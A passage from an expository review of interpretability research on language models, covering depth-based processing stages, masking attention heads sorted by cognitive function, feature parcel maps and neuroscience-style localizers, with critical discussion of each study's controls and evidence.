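The next stage is **feature engineering**, in which the model builds up information such as what a word means in its context. When probes were used to classify whether a word like "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, their accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle. However, the plotted accuracies for five of the models reach only a little over 60%, and chance is 50%. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) provides better evidence. Probes at 60% of the depth of Llama 3 models mostly did better than probes on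 the last layer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the sentiment of financial news was 67% at that depth, compared with 61% on the last layer. There were exceptions, such as a set of Italian legal questions, on which accuracy was 55% at that depth and 60% on the last layer.

At these depths the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. Lad and colleagues conclude that the features are present but that the model isn't yet using them to predict the next token. The uncertainty could also come partly from the lens, which is less reliable far from the last layer.

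**Prediction ensembling** begins around the middle of the model, where the logit lens's predictions become steadily more certain. The main evidence comes from neurons, the units between an MLP layer's two matrices. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows how the neuron affects every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. In all 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the model.

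Lad and colleagues tested whether these neurons work as a group by training probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction. This is only modest evidence for an ensemble, because several partly informative signals will usually predict better than one, whether or not the model combines them.

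In the last stage, **residual sharpening**, the model lowers the scores of unlikely tokens. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers, and the MLP layers' outputs grow larger. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row, in the pattern 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks from the second half of a model made its predictions more certain, and repeating those from 80 to 90% of the way through also improved scores on standard benchmarks. This is the most direct test of the four, because the expected effect grew when the supposed operation was repeated.

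The abstract of the later NeurIPS conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the fourth stage "residual calibration" and calls the scheme a "hypothesis" for interpreting how models use depth, rather than a "framework". The description of the stage is unchanged, but the new name implies that confidence comes to match accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. The repeated-layer experiment showed that confidence rises, not that it matches accuracy better. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) examines calibration at different depths and describes a late "confidence correction phase", which is some independent support for the new name.

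### Testing detokenization without running the model

The results of probing and deletion depend on the text researchers choose. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by examining the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model.

Each vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. Leaving out a scaling factor and two terms that depend only on the earlier token, a head's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ expands to

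$$(e_i + p_i)W(e_j + p_j)^{\top} = e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top}$$

The first term on the right depends only on which two tokens are involved. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. When the current token was "tarian", the earlier token with the highest value in one head was "Liber". In another head, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" had high values when the current token was "Jackson".

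They then scored all 12 heads on how well this term separates tokens that can combine with the current one from tokens that can't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Eight heads scored above 0.5. The best scored 0.88 and the worst 0.29, so a few heads seem to favour tokens that can't combine. The terms involving position favoured nearby tokens. Together, these preferences direct attention to tokens that are both close and related, which is what detokenization requires.

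The result also conflicts with the idea that the first layer depends only on the current token, at least in GPT-2. It strengthens the case for detokenization but changes where the stage begins. However, the weights of one attention layer can't show that, after attending to "Liber", the model builds a single representation of "Libertarian", or that later layers use it.

### Depth on reasoning tasks

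How well a model tolerates having its middle layers swapped may depend on the task. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which swapping middle layers had little effect on general tasks but did affect mathematics and logic. One would expect this if some problems require computing results in order, while most tokens in ordinary text do not.

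Chauhan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then replaced one layer's activations with another's, without changing the order of the layers. The middle layers were the hardest to replace in GPT-2 and Gemma, but in DeepSeek, layers became more interchangeable with depth.

Chauhan and colleagues had expected the models to gather information in early layers and apply rules in later ones. They replaced the activation for "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy" with the activation for "great" from another prompt, then asked whether Dave was great. In GPT-2, the answer matched the replacement about half the time when they made the swap at the first layer, but only about 5% of the time by layer 6. They infer that the model had already processed the rule's conclusion by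 then. The experiment can't show whether the model had applied the rule, because it may only have copied the conclusion to another position.

Some of the sentence's content probably moved to the punctuation. In the last five layers of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high even when the researchers set every activation to zero except those at the full stops and question mark. Gemma had no layer where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. No theory of human reading would suggest looking for a stage in which a sentence's content collects at its full stop, and such a stage wouldn't apply to every model.

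### Comparison with the recall-to-expression scheme

The four depth-based stages look similar to the four-stage scheme for attention heads, but they divide the work differently:

| Position | Recall-to-expression scheme | Depth-based scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First | Recall stored knowledge | Join tokens into words and names |
| Second | Identify structure and meaning in the prompt | Build features such as meaning in context |
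| Third | Reason | Turn features into likely next tokens |
| Fourth | Prepare the answer for output | Remove unlikely tokens |

The depth-based scheme puts recall of stored facts in the second stage, after the model has assembled the name they belong to, which avoids the other scheme's problem of putting recall first. The depth-based scheme has no stage for reasoning, and half of its stages are for choosing a token, which is what the model is trained to do.

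The stage names are metaphors too, though most come from machine learning. Feature engineering usually means designing a model's inputs by hand, and an ensemble usually combines the predictions of separately trained models. Neither term describes what happens inside a transformer very well. The stages would still pass McDermott's renaming test, because each has its own measurements.

The number of stages is less certain. Lad and colleagues added a fourth because prediction neurons became rarer in the last tenth of the layers while the output was still changing. This interpretation is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the curves. Researchers could test the number of stages on held-out data, as Anderson and colleagues did in their EEG study. This would mean setting the boundaries using some of the models, predicting where they should fall in another model family, and checking whether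 four stages do better than three or five.

The curves are also averages over many tokens, and averages can make abrupt changes look gradual. If each token's prediction settled suddenly at a layer anywhere between 10 and 30, the average would change smoothly across those layers, even though no token went through a long stage of becoming more certain. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that individual tokens may take different paths, that the boundaries are approximate, and that one layer may contain several stages. Finding the point of change for each token separately would show whether the stages describe how the model processes a token or appear only in the average over a million tokens.

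## Masking components sorted by cognitive function

Lad and colleagues measured layers first and named the stages afterwards. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead started with eight mental functions, used a probe to find the attention heads associated with each one, and masked those heads to see whether the model lost the function. The survey by Zheng and colleagues did not include such a test.

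### Questions labelled by function

Ma and colleagues drew 750 questions from five public collections. Some are arithmetic word problems, and others test common sense or ask whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o split each question into subquestions and gave each subquestion one of eight labels. Four are for lower-level functions:

- retrieval, which means finding something in the prompt
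- knowledge recall
- semantic understanding
- syntactic understanding

The other four functions are higher-order: mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. Three annotators discarded poor decompositions and corrected labels. The resulting dataset, CogQA, has 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions.

One question asks what a newspaper subscription costs if the normal price is $80 and the discount is 45%. The first two subquestions, which ask for the normal price and the percentage discount, are labeled retrieval. The next two, which ask for the discount in dollars ($36) and the final price ($44), are labeled calculation.

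The eight labels came before any measurement of the models, and two of them are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o's instructions define inference as drawing conclusions from evidence by logical rules, and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions from premises by rules of logic. When Ma and colleagues plotted how the heads ranked for each function, reasoning, inference and decision-making were close together. They interpret this as a modular organisation like the brain's. It could also mean the three labels describe much the same thing, but the method has no way to merge them.

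### From a probe to a list of heads

To find the heads for each function, Ma and colleagues had the model answer every subquestion with the earlier subquestions and answers in its prompt. They then took these steps:

1. Another language model picked up to five important tokens in the answer.
2. For each head, they averaged the output over those tokens and attached the average output of its layer.
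3. They trained one probe on all the heads together to predict the subquestion's label.
4. They scored each head by how much it contributed to the probe's prediction of each label.
5. They ranked the heads for each function and kept those above the "elbow", the point where the curve of scores flattens out.

The score in the fourth step is

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_h}\cdot x_h\right]$$

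where $x_h$ is the input from head $h$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probe's score for function $c$. A head scores highly if its output is large and the probe is sensitive to it.

The probe predicted the right label for 75 to 85% of the test subquestions, depending on the model, but it might have relied partly on the form of the answer. Answers to calculation questions are usually numbers, and answers to decision questions usually name one of the options. A head that responds to digits would help the probe identify calculation even if other components did the arithmetic. Retrieval questions with numerical answers, such as the newspaper's price, make this shortcut less reliable but don't remove it.

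The list of heads also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In Llama3.1-8B, masking the top 30 retrieval heads left 46% of retrieval answers intact when the probe had read the selected tokens, but 84% when it had read only the first token. Ma and colleagues therefore used the selected tokens. But masking the top 50 heads left only 12% of answers intact when the probe had read the whole answer, compared with 48% when it had read the selected tokens.

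The paper describes the heads for each function as sparse because fewer than 7% of the heads in Llama3.1-8B had importance scores above a low threshold. The elbow method produces longer lists. For Llama3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the eight lists contain 828 entries in total. Across the six models, the entries add up to between 74% and 93% of the number of heads. Unless the lists overlap a lot, most heads in these models belong to at least one function, which isn't sparse.

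### Masking the heads

Ma and colleagues masked a head by shrinking its output to about a thousandth of its normal size. They did this in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads.

Their accuracy measure counts an answer as unaffected if it is similar enough to the answer the model gave before masking. It therefore measures change, not correctness. These are some of the results for Llama3.1-8B:

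| Function tested | Answers unaffected, random heads masked | Answers unaffected, function's own heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 85% | 8% |
| Knowledge recall | 84% | 38% |
| Calculation | 83% | 66% |
| Inference | 70% | 53% |
| Logical reasoning | 55% | 5% |
| Decision-making | 91% | 5% |

In all six models, masking the retrieval heads damaged retrieval more than masking random heads did. This pattern had exceptions for other functions. In Llama3.2-3B, 80% of calculation answers survived masking the calculation heads, but only 70% survived masking random heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking the logical reasoning heads damaged logical reasoning no more than masking random heads did.

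The tests were also small. The percentages are consistent with about 170 retrieval questions, 99 recall questions and only 22 decision questions. Ma and colleagues report no error bars. A drop from 20 unaffected decisions to one is still clear, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

They conclude that a model whose score falls to zero can't perform the function without those heads. But the model may instead have stopped following instructions. The prompt requires a fixed answer format with the placeholder "Your answer here", and in a follow-up study described below, one masked model answered with exactly those words. That failure reveals little about which mental function the model lost.

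In another example, the effect of masking looks more specific. A model with its calculation heads masked was trying to solve a pair of equations. It still explained in readable English how to eliminate one variable, but then multiplied 27 by 4 and got 100. This is the sort of mistake one would expect if the masking had damaged arithmetic and left language mostly intact.

### Retrieval heads tested on recall

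To check that each set of heads was specific to one function, Ma and colleagues masked the retrieval heads during recall questions and the recall heads during retrieval questions. If the heads are specific, masking each set should impair its own function but not the other, a pattern called a double dissociation.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval accuracy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.71% | 83.84% |
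| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.24% | 33.33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.29% | 38.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29% | 53.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24% | 57.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18% | 30.30% |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation. Masking its retrieval heads roughly halved retrieval accuracy without reducing recall accuracy, while masking its recall heads had nearly the opposite effect.

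Llama3.1-8B doesn't show a double dissociation on this measure. Masking the recall heads mostly spared retrieval, but masking the retrieval heads reduced recall accuracy slightly more than masking the recall heads. The difference is only five questions out of about 99, too small to show that the retrieval heads matter more for recall. But the result contradicts Ma and colleagues' general claim that masking a function's own heads causes a significantly larger drop than masking other heads.

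Their other measure, COMET, does support their conclusion. On recall questions, this score, designed for evaluating machine translation, fell from 87.85 to 72.05 when they masked Llama's retrieval heads and to 56.93 when they masked its recall heads. The two measures may differ because COMET is graded, whereas accuracy counts each answer as either affected or unaffected. Masking either set of heads might change a similarly large number of recall answers, but masking the recall heads might change them more drastically.

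The sets also differed in size. The elbow method selected 118 retrieval heads and 105 recall heads in Llama3.1-8B, so if these were the sets masked, as the method implies, the retrieval test removed 13 more heads. In Qwen3-8B it selected 115 and 119, too small a difference to matter much. A fairer test would mask the same number of heads from each list and exclude any that appear on both, since masking a shared head could damage both functions.

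Llama's one-sided result might also be genuine. One recall question asks what a surfer typically needs to catch waves. A model can't recall the answer unless it picks out "surfer" and "waves" from the prompt, so damage to retrieval could prevent recall. But a model can find the price of a newspaper in the prompt without recalling any facts about newspapers.

### Steering the same heads

If masking the heads associated with a function removes that function, strengthening those heads might improve it. For each head, Ma and colleagues calculated the difference between its average output on questions the model answered correctly and its average output on those the model answered incorrectly. They then shifted the head's output in the direction of that difference while the model answered new questions.

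The first test had 49 questions whose answers appeared in a paragraph in the prompt. Steering the retrieval heads improved all four models tested. The gains ranged from two more correct answers for Qwen3-8B to nine more for Qwen3-4B.

The second test used 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Steering the calculation heads improved the four models by 0, 1, 2 and 2 points. The two Qwen models already scored above 90%, but the Llama models scored 82% and 64%, which left them plenty of room to improve. Steering the semantic understanding heads also gave gains of 0 to 2 points.

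The retrieval gains are more convincing, but they don't show that the heads are specialised for retrieval. The steering direction separates right answers from wrong ones, so it may represent something like confidence or attention to the question. Ma and colleagues could have tested for this specialisation by steering random heads, or the recall heads, on the same 49 questions.

### A hierarchy in the heads or in the questions

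Ma and colleagues also claim that the functions form a hierarchy. They masked the heads for one lower-level function in Llama3.1-8B throughout a chain of subquestions and checked the later answers. None of the calculation, inference, logical reasoning or decision answers were still correct when the retrieval heads were masked, but all the logical reasoning and decision answers were still correct when the syntactic heads were masked.

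The newspaper question shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose the masked model gives the price as $8 instead of $80. The prompt for the next subquestion, which is about the discount, then contains the wrong price. Even with perfect arithmetic, the model would calculate 45% of $8, answer $3.60, and appear to have lost the ability to calculate.

In the earlier test, only 8.24% of retrieval answers survived the masking of the retrieval heads. If a calculation depends on two retrieved numbers and the errors are independent, both numbers will survive in

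$$0.0824^2 \approx 0.7\%$$

of cases. A score of zero on later steps is therefore about what one would expect even if the components for calculation worked normally. The mask also stays on during the calculation, so the model may have trouble reading the numbers even when the prompt is right.

Researchers could separate these explanations with two more tests. In the first, they would keep the mask on but supply correct answers to the earlier subquestions. If calculation recovered, that would mean it does not need the retrieval heads directly. In the second, they would remove the mask but leave the wrong answers in the prompt to see how much damage they do by themselves.

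Neither test would show a sequence of stages inside the model. Answering each subquestion takes at least one forward pass, and usually several, so the dependence is between pieces of text. That dependence was also present from the start, because GPT-4o had instructions to derive each subquestion from the main question and the previous subquestion.

### The version for models that read images

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, December 2025) applied the approach to six models that accept both images and text. Its dataset, CogVision, has 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions. CogVision also has eight functions, but they differ from the earlier eight. Three are visual, such as recognising colours and shapes. Logical operations now come under mathematical reasoning, and there is no separate function for syntax. Image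 models need visual categories, but that doesn't explain why logic is no longer separate from mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues used a better method. They trained a separate probe for each head and function, and took the top 10% of heads for every function, so all the sets within a model were the same size. They used a language model to judge whether answers were correct and averaged the results over five runs.

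The effects of masking varied widely. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the inference heads left only 1% of inference answers correct, compared with 85% when random heads were masked. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the mathematics heads had about the same effect as masking random heads, leaving 72.6% and 72.9% of mathematical answers unaffected. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of masking 48 times, once for each function in each model. In 11 of these comparisons, the p-value was above the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Chance alone would put only two or three of the 48 below that threshold, so the method tends to find heads that matter, but not for every function in every model. Self-repair by other components may have hidden the damage in some of the failures.

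There is also some evidence that the sets are distinct. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the heads assigned to any function were assigned to more than one. If each function's 10% were a random selection, the expected share would be

$$1-\frac{8(0.1)(0.9)^7}{1-0.9^8} \approx 33\%$$

so the real sets overlap less than random ones would. They are less stable when the prompt changes. The ranking of heads barely changed when Jiang and colleagues used different starting values for the probe or a different model to select the tokens. It changed noticeably when they removed the main question or the earlier answers from the prompt. Heads with fixed functions should keep them when the same subquestion appears in a shorter prompt.

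They also tested whether the heads mattered on other datasets:

| Model | OK-VQA, before and after masking visual recognition heads | Clevr-Math, before and after masking mathematics heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma, smaller version | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
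| Gemma, larger version | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

Both datasets consist of questions about images. Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all models, but only three of the 12 results are large. The heads found with CogVision may often be specific to its questions or prompt, or the other models may have alternative ways to reach an answer. In either case, "visual recognition heads" is too broad a name for heads that can be masked in five of the six models with little effect on answers to questions about images.

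### Grouping features before naming them

Researchers can let the data form groups and name their functions later, instead of choosing the functions in advance. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with features from sparse autoencoders in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. For the small model Gemma2-2B, they began with more than 400,000 features from all 26 layers. They discarded features that were rarely active or responded too broadly, then clustered the rest by their responses to answers from many datasets. They call the resulting 270 groups parcels, after the regions in brain maps. A parcel can include features from several layers.

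The later steps relied increasingly on human and machine judgement:

| Part of the map | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which features belong together | Similar responses, with a slight preference for nearby layers |
| The number of parcels | 40% from the quality of the clustering, 60% from a language model's ratings of the parcels' descriptions |
| The parcels' names | A language model that examined keywords and the most activating examples |
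| 45 cognitive capabilities | Terms collected from 5,683 research papers on language models |
| Links between parcels and capabilities | Half from activity and the effects of steering, half from the similarity of the written descriptions |
| Four levels of capability | Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying educational goals, and similarities between definitions |

To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues maximised

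$$C(k) = 0.4\,G(k) + 0.3\,Q(k) + 0.3\,[1-R(k)]$$

where $k$ is the number of parcels, $G$ measures the quality of the clustering, $Q$ is the quality of the descriptions and $R$ is how much the descriptions repeat one another. All three are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The number 270 is thus partly the number at which a language model could write good, distinct descriptions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't count these ratings as independent evidence for the map.

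Their best evidence for the parcels comes from testing whether the written descriptions were accurate rather than merely plausible. They used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active on 40 held-out datasets. These predictions were more accurate than those from random clusters, individual neurons or keywords alone.

The links between parcels and capabilities have less independent support. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. However, Sun and colleagues had chosen the links partly because steering those parcels changed that probability, so this result partly reflects how they chose the links.

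The four levels are perception, representation, abstraction and application. Parcels at each level had descriptions closer to that level's definition than to the others', but similarity between descriptions had already helped decide which parcels were assigned to each level. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models did better on questions that combined two facts if their training also included questions about single facts. This shows that practice on simple questions can help with harder ones, but not that Gemma2-2B has four levels.

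The names are riskier when used to explain a model's mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma2-2B had more activity in parcels with names like "Binary Fact-Check" when it answered truthfully. Sun and colleagues infer that false answers result from weak evaluation of misleading ideas. This is reverse inference, from an active component to a mental process. But a parcel called "Country Identification" was more active during false answers on TruthfulQA and during true answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, and its name doesn't explain this reversal.

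Some uses of the map don't depend on the parcels' names. Sun and colleagues steered a few parcels and raised the rate at which Gemma2-2B refused harmful requests in one test from 38% to 99%. The same intervention would work if the parcels were numbered instead of named. A classifier using the parcels also detected socially biased answers with a score of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance, but a probe on the model's ordinary activations scored 0.999.

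When comparing language models with people, Sun and colleagues point out that a person may have to recall something read earlier, while a model can still have the text in its prompt. Tasks with the same name may therefore require different operations.

### What a random-head control rules out

If a model fails after a researcher masks 100 chosen heads, losing any 100 heads might have had the same effect. Masking 100 random heads tests this. The number of heads masked can matter even when they are chosen at random. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jiang and colleagues found that masking 10% of heads at random did little harm, but masking more than 25% caused a sharp decline.

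The control leaves other explanations open. The scoring formula in *Cognitive Mirrors* favours heads with large outputs, for example, and those heads may matter more for every task. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of random heads | Losing any heads would do this much damage |
| Random heads from the same layers with similarly large outputs | The chosen heads are influential because of their position or size |
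| Heads chosen for another function | The chosen heads matter for everything |
| Heads chosen for a meaningless label | The procedure finds damaging heads for any label |
| Heads chosen by a rival taxonomy | Another description fits the same damage as well or better |

In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) used an irrelevant factor as a control in a study of jealousy. Psychological theory suggests that jealousy depends on whether a rival is superior and whether the area of competition matters to the person. Shou and Guan looked for representations of both factors in eight models, and also for a representation of whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. The day should have no effect on jealousy, so an apparent effect would make the method suspect.

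A similar control for CogQA could treat having an even number of letters in the subquestion as a ninth "function". The researcher would use the probe to rank heads for it, then mask the top 100. If this hurt performance on the even-letter subquestions much more than masking random heads did, the same result would be poor evidence for any of the eight real functions.

Even a set of heads that passes all of these tests may be mislabeled. Suppose masking the "decision-making" heads ruins performance only on decision questions. The heads might weigh the options, or they might only copy the chosen option from the prompt, as the correct letter heads in Chinchilla do. In either case, masking them would hurt decision questions more than masking random heads or recall heads. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher needs tasks for which they lead to different predictions, such as decisions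 that the model must state in its own words and copying tasks that involve no decision. The localizers used in brain imaging have the same limitation.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, compares two rival accounts of how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. One credits induction heads, and the other credits function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. Researchers had earlier concluded from ablation experiments that induction heads were essential. Yin and Steinhardt ablated both kinds in 12 models and found that in-context learning depended mostly on function vector heads. Comparing induction heads only with random heads could not have shown this, because function vector heads would not have been tested separately.

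CogQA would allow the same kind of comparison. Researchers could label the subquestions by the form of the answer, such as a number, a listed option or a phrase copied from the prompt, and run the same probe to find heads for each form. They could then see which set of labels better predicts where accuracy falls when each group of heads is masked. Retrieval questions with numerical answers would be particularly informative. If masking the "calculation" heads lowers accuracy on these questions as much as on sums, those heads probably handle numbers in general rather than calculation specifically.

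## Finding specialised units with methods from brain imaging

Ma and colleagues had to train a probe to find the heads for each function. Brain imaging researchers have an older method, called a functional localizer, that needs only two sets of stimuli. To find the parts of the brain that process language, for example, they record someone's brain activity as they read sentences, and again as they read lists of invented words such as "wam" and "goving". The researchers then pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so visual activity mostly cancels out, as it would in Donders's subtraction method.

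A localizer shows only which places respond. In a language model, researchers can also remove those places and see which abilities suffer.

### The language localizer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same kind of stimuli to look for language units in 18 models. A unit here is a single number in the residual stream at a particular layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position, which makes 131,072 units. The procedure has four steps:

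1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Record the size of every unit's activation at the last token.
3. Score each unit by how reliably it responds more to sentences.
4. Keep the top 1%, set them to zero, and test the model again.

The score is the statistic from Welch's t-test:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{s}_i - \bar{n}_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i)/240 + \mathrm{Var}(n_i)/240}}$$

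Here $\bar{s}_i$ and $\bar{n}_i$ are unit $i$'s average responses to sentences and non-words. A unit scores highly if the gap between them is large compared with how much its responses vary.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the ablations on ten models. After losing its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the same number of random units. Removing just 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks if they were language units, but had little effect if they were chosen at random. The language units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code, much like language regions in the brain.

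The effects of damage show a weaker parallel between models and brains. People with injuries confined to their language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't process any question put to it in words, so it fails at everything. They therefore couldn't show a double dissociation between language and reasoning.

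Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect these units may have little to do with language. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them even slightly can ruin a model. Methods that look for differences in activation tend to select such units, and setting them to zero would badly damage the model. A random 1% of units would contain few of them, so the random control wouldn't reveal the problem.

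A narrower use of the localizer provides some evidence against this explanation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) contrasted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they ran the localizer separately on two halves of the sentences. Between 63 and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves. When they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap fell to about 1%. Units that stand out whatever the contrast would have been selected in both halves of this control too.

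Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. For the selected units, the drop ranged from 0.8% in a DeepSeek model to 20.9% in a Gemma model.

Linguistic theory sorts the patterns into 12 categories, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether patterns in the same category shared units. Patterns of agreement did. For example, those that match a noun with "this" or "these" shared 69% of their units on average. But patterns involving quantifiers, such as "every", shared hardly any, although each had reliable units of its own. The test therefore did not support some of the categories borrowed from linguistics.

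### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

Neuroscientists have localizers for other networks too. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, so its localizer contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want. Its localizer compares stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, which also misrepresents the world but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

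AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both on ten models. In only three models, removing the arithmetic units lowered performance on difficult mathematics more than removing random units did. In four, removing the social units lowered performance on false-belief questions more than removing random units did. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the study used only one benchmark for each ability.

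AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, who both worked on that study, then took part in a larger test with less encouraging results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they set 1% of the units to zero in one of three ways:

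- the units that responded most strongly to the localizer
- the units that responded least
- random units, with 15 different selections per model

They tested the social units on three sets of stories about beliefs, and the arithmetic units on one set of written mathematics problems and two benchmarks with images. Removing the top units did not reliably lower performance more than the controls did. On the written mathematics problems, removing the *least* responsive units lowered performance significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones.

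Jamaa and colleagues also removed the arithmetic units before the social tests. On all three sets of stories, this lowered accuracy more than removing the social units did. The two sets of units therefore don't show a double dissociation.

This result is a little less strange than it sounds, because the human multiple demand network isn't specific to arithmetic. Keeping track of who knows what in a long story is also hard, so units that help with any hard task could matter there too. But that wouldn't explain why the units selected as social had so little effect.

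Jamaa and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the localizers use limited material, with only ten stories of each kind in the social localizer and only addition and subtraction in the arithmetic one. The other is that the researchers looked only at the output of each layer, whereas reasoning may depend on activations inside the layers.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of stimuli by using GPT-5 to write 1,400 new ones modelled on material from brain imaging experiments, including stories about beliefs, moral responsibility and economic games. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). In people, the two abilities seem to share brain regions.

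Across 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, removing the social units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind tasks and 0.30 on pragmatics tasks, on the log-odds scale that this type of regression normally uses. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the least responsive units. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, a difference of 0.06 is just over one percentage point. Most of the drop therefore came from setting any units to zero, rather than from which units were chosen.

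The damage may not have been specific to social reasoning either. Tsvilodub and colleagues couldn't show that it was greater for pragmatics than for general language. With two of the main localizers, it was about as large on entity tracking, which involves remembering which object is in which box. False-belief stories plausibly require entity tracking too, since someone usually moves an object while someone else is away.

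### Attribution patching

A unit can respond strongly to a task without affecting the model's answer. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studied a model trained to keep similar units close together, and found units that responded more strongly to false-belief stories. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the study didn't test whether those units contributed to the model's answers.

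Activation patching is an alternative, but a large model has over a million MLP neurons, and patching them one at a time would take over a million runs for each question. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. *AtP* (2024) reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how the output would respond to small changes.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this method on pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (*are*) and "The key on the table" (*is*). A neuron's score is

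$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where the two $z_i$ are its activations on the two questions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the original answer over the alternative. The derivative says how much the lead would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. These invented numbers show why a neuron needs both parts to score highly:

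| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects plurals and affects the verb | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detects plurals but doesn't affect the verb | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but ignores plurals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary localizer could select the neuron in the second row.

The estimate assumes that the lead changes in a straight line as the activation changes. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, $g$ the derivative and $h$ the rate at which the derivative itself changes, then

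$$\text{true effect} = g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2 + \dots$$

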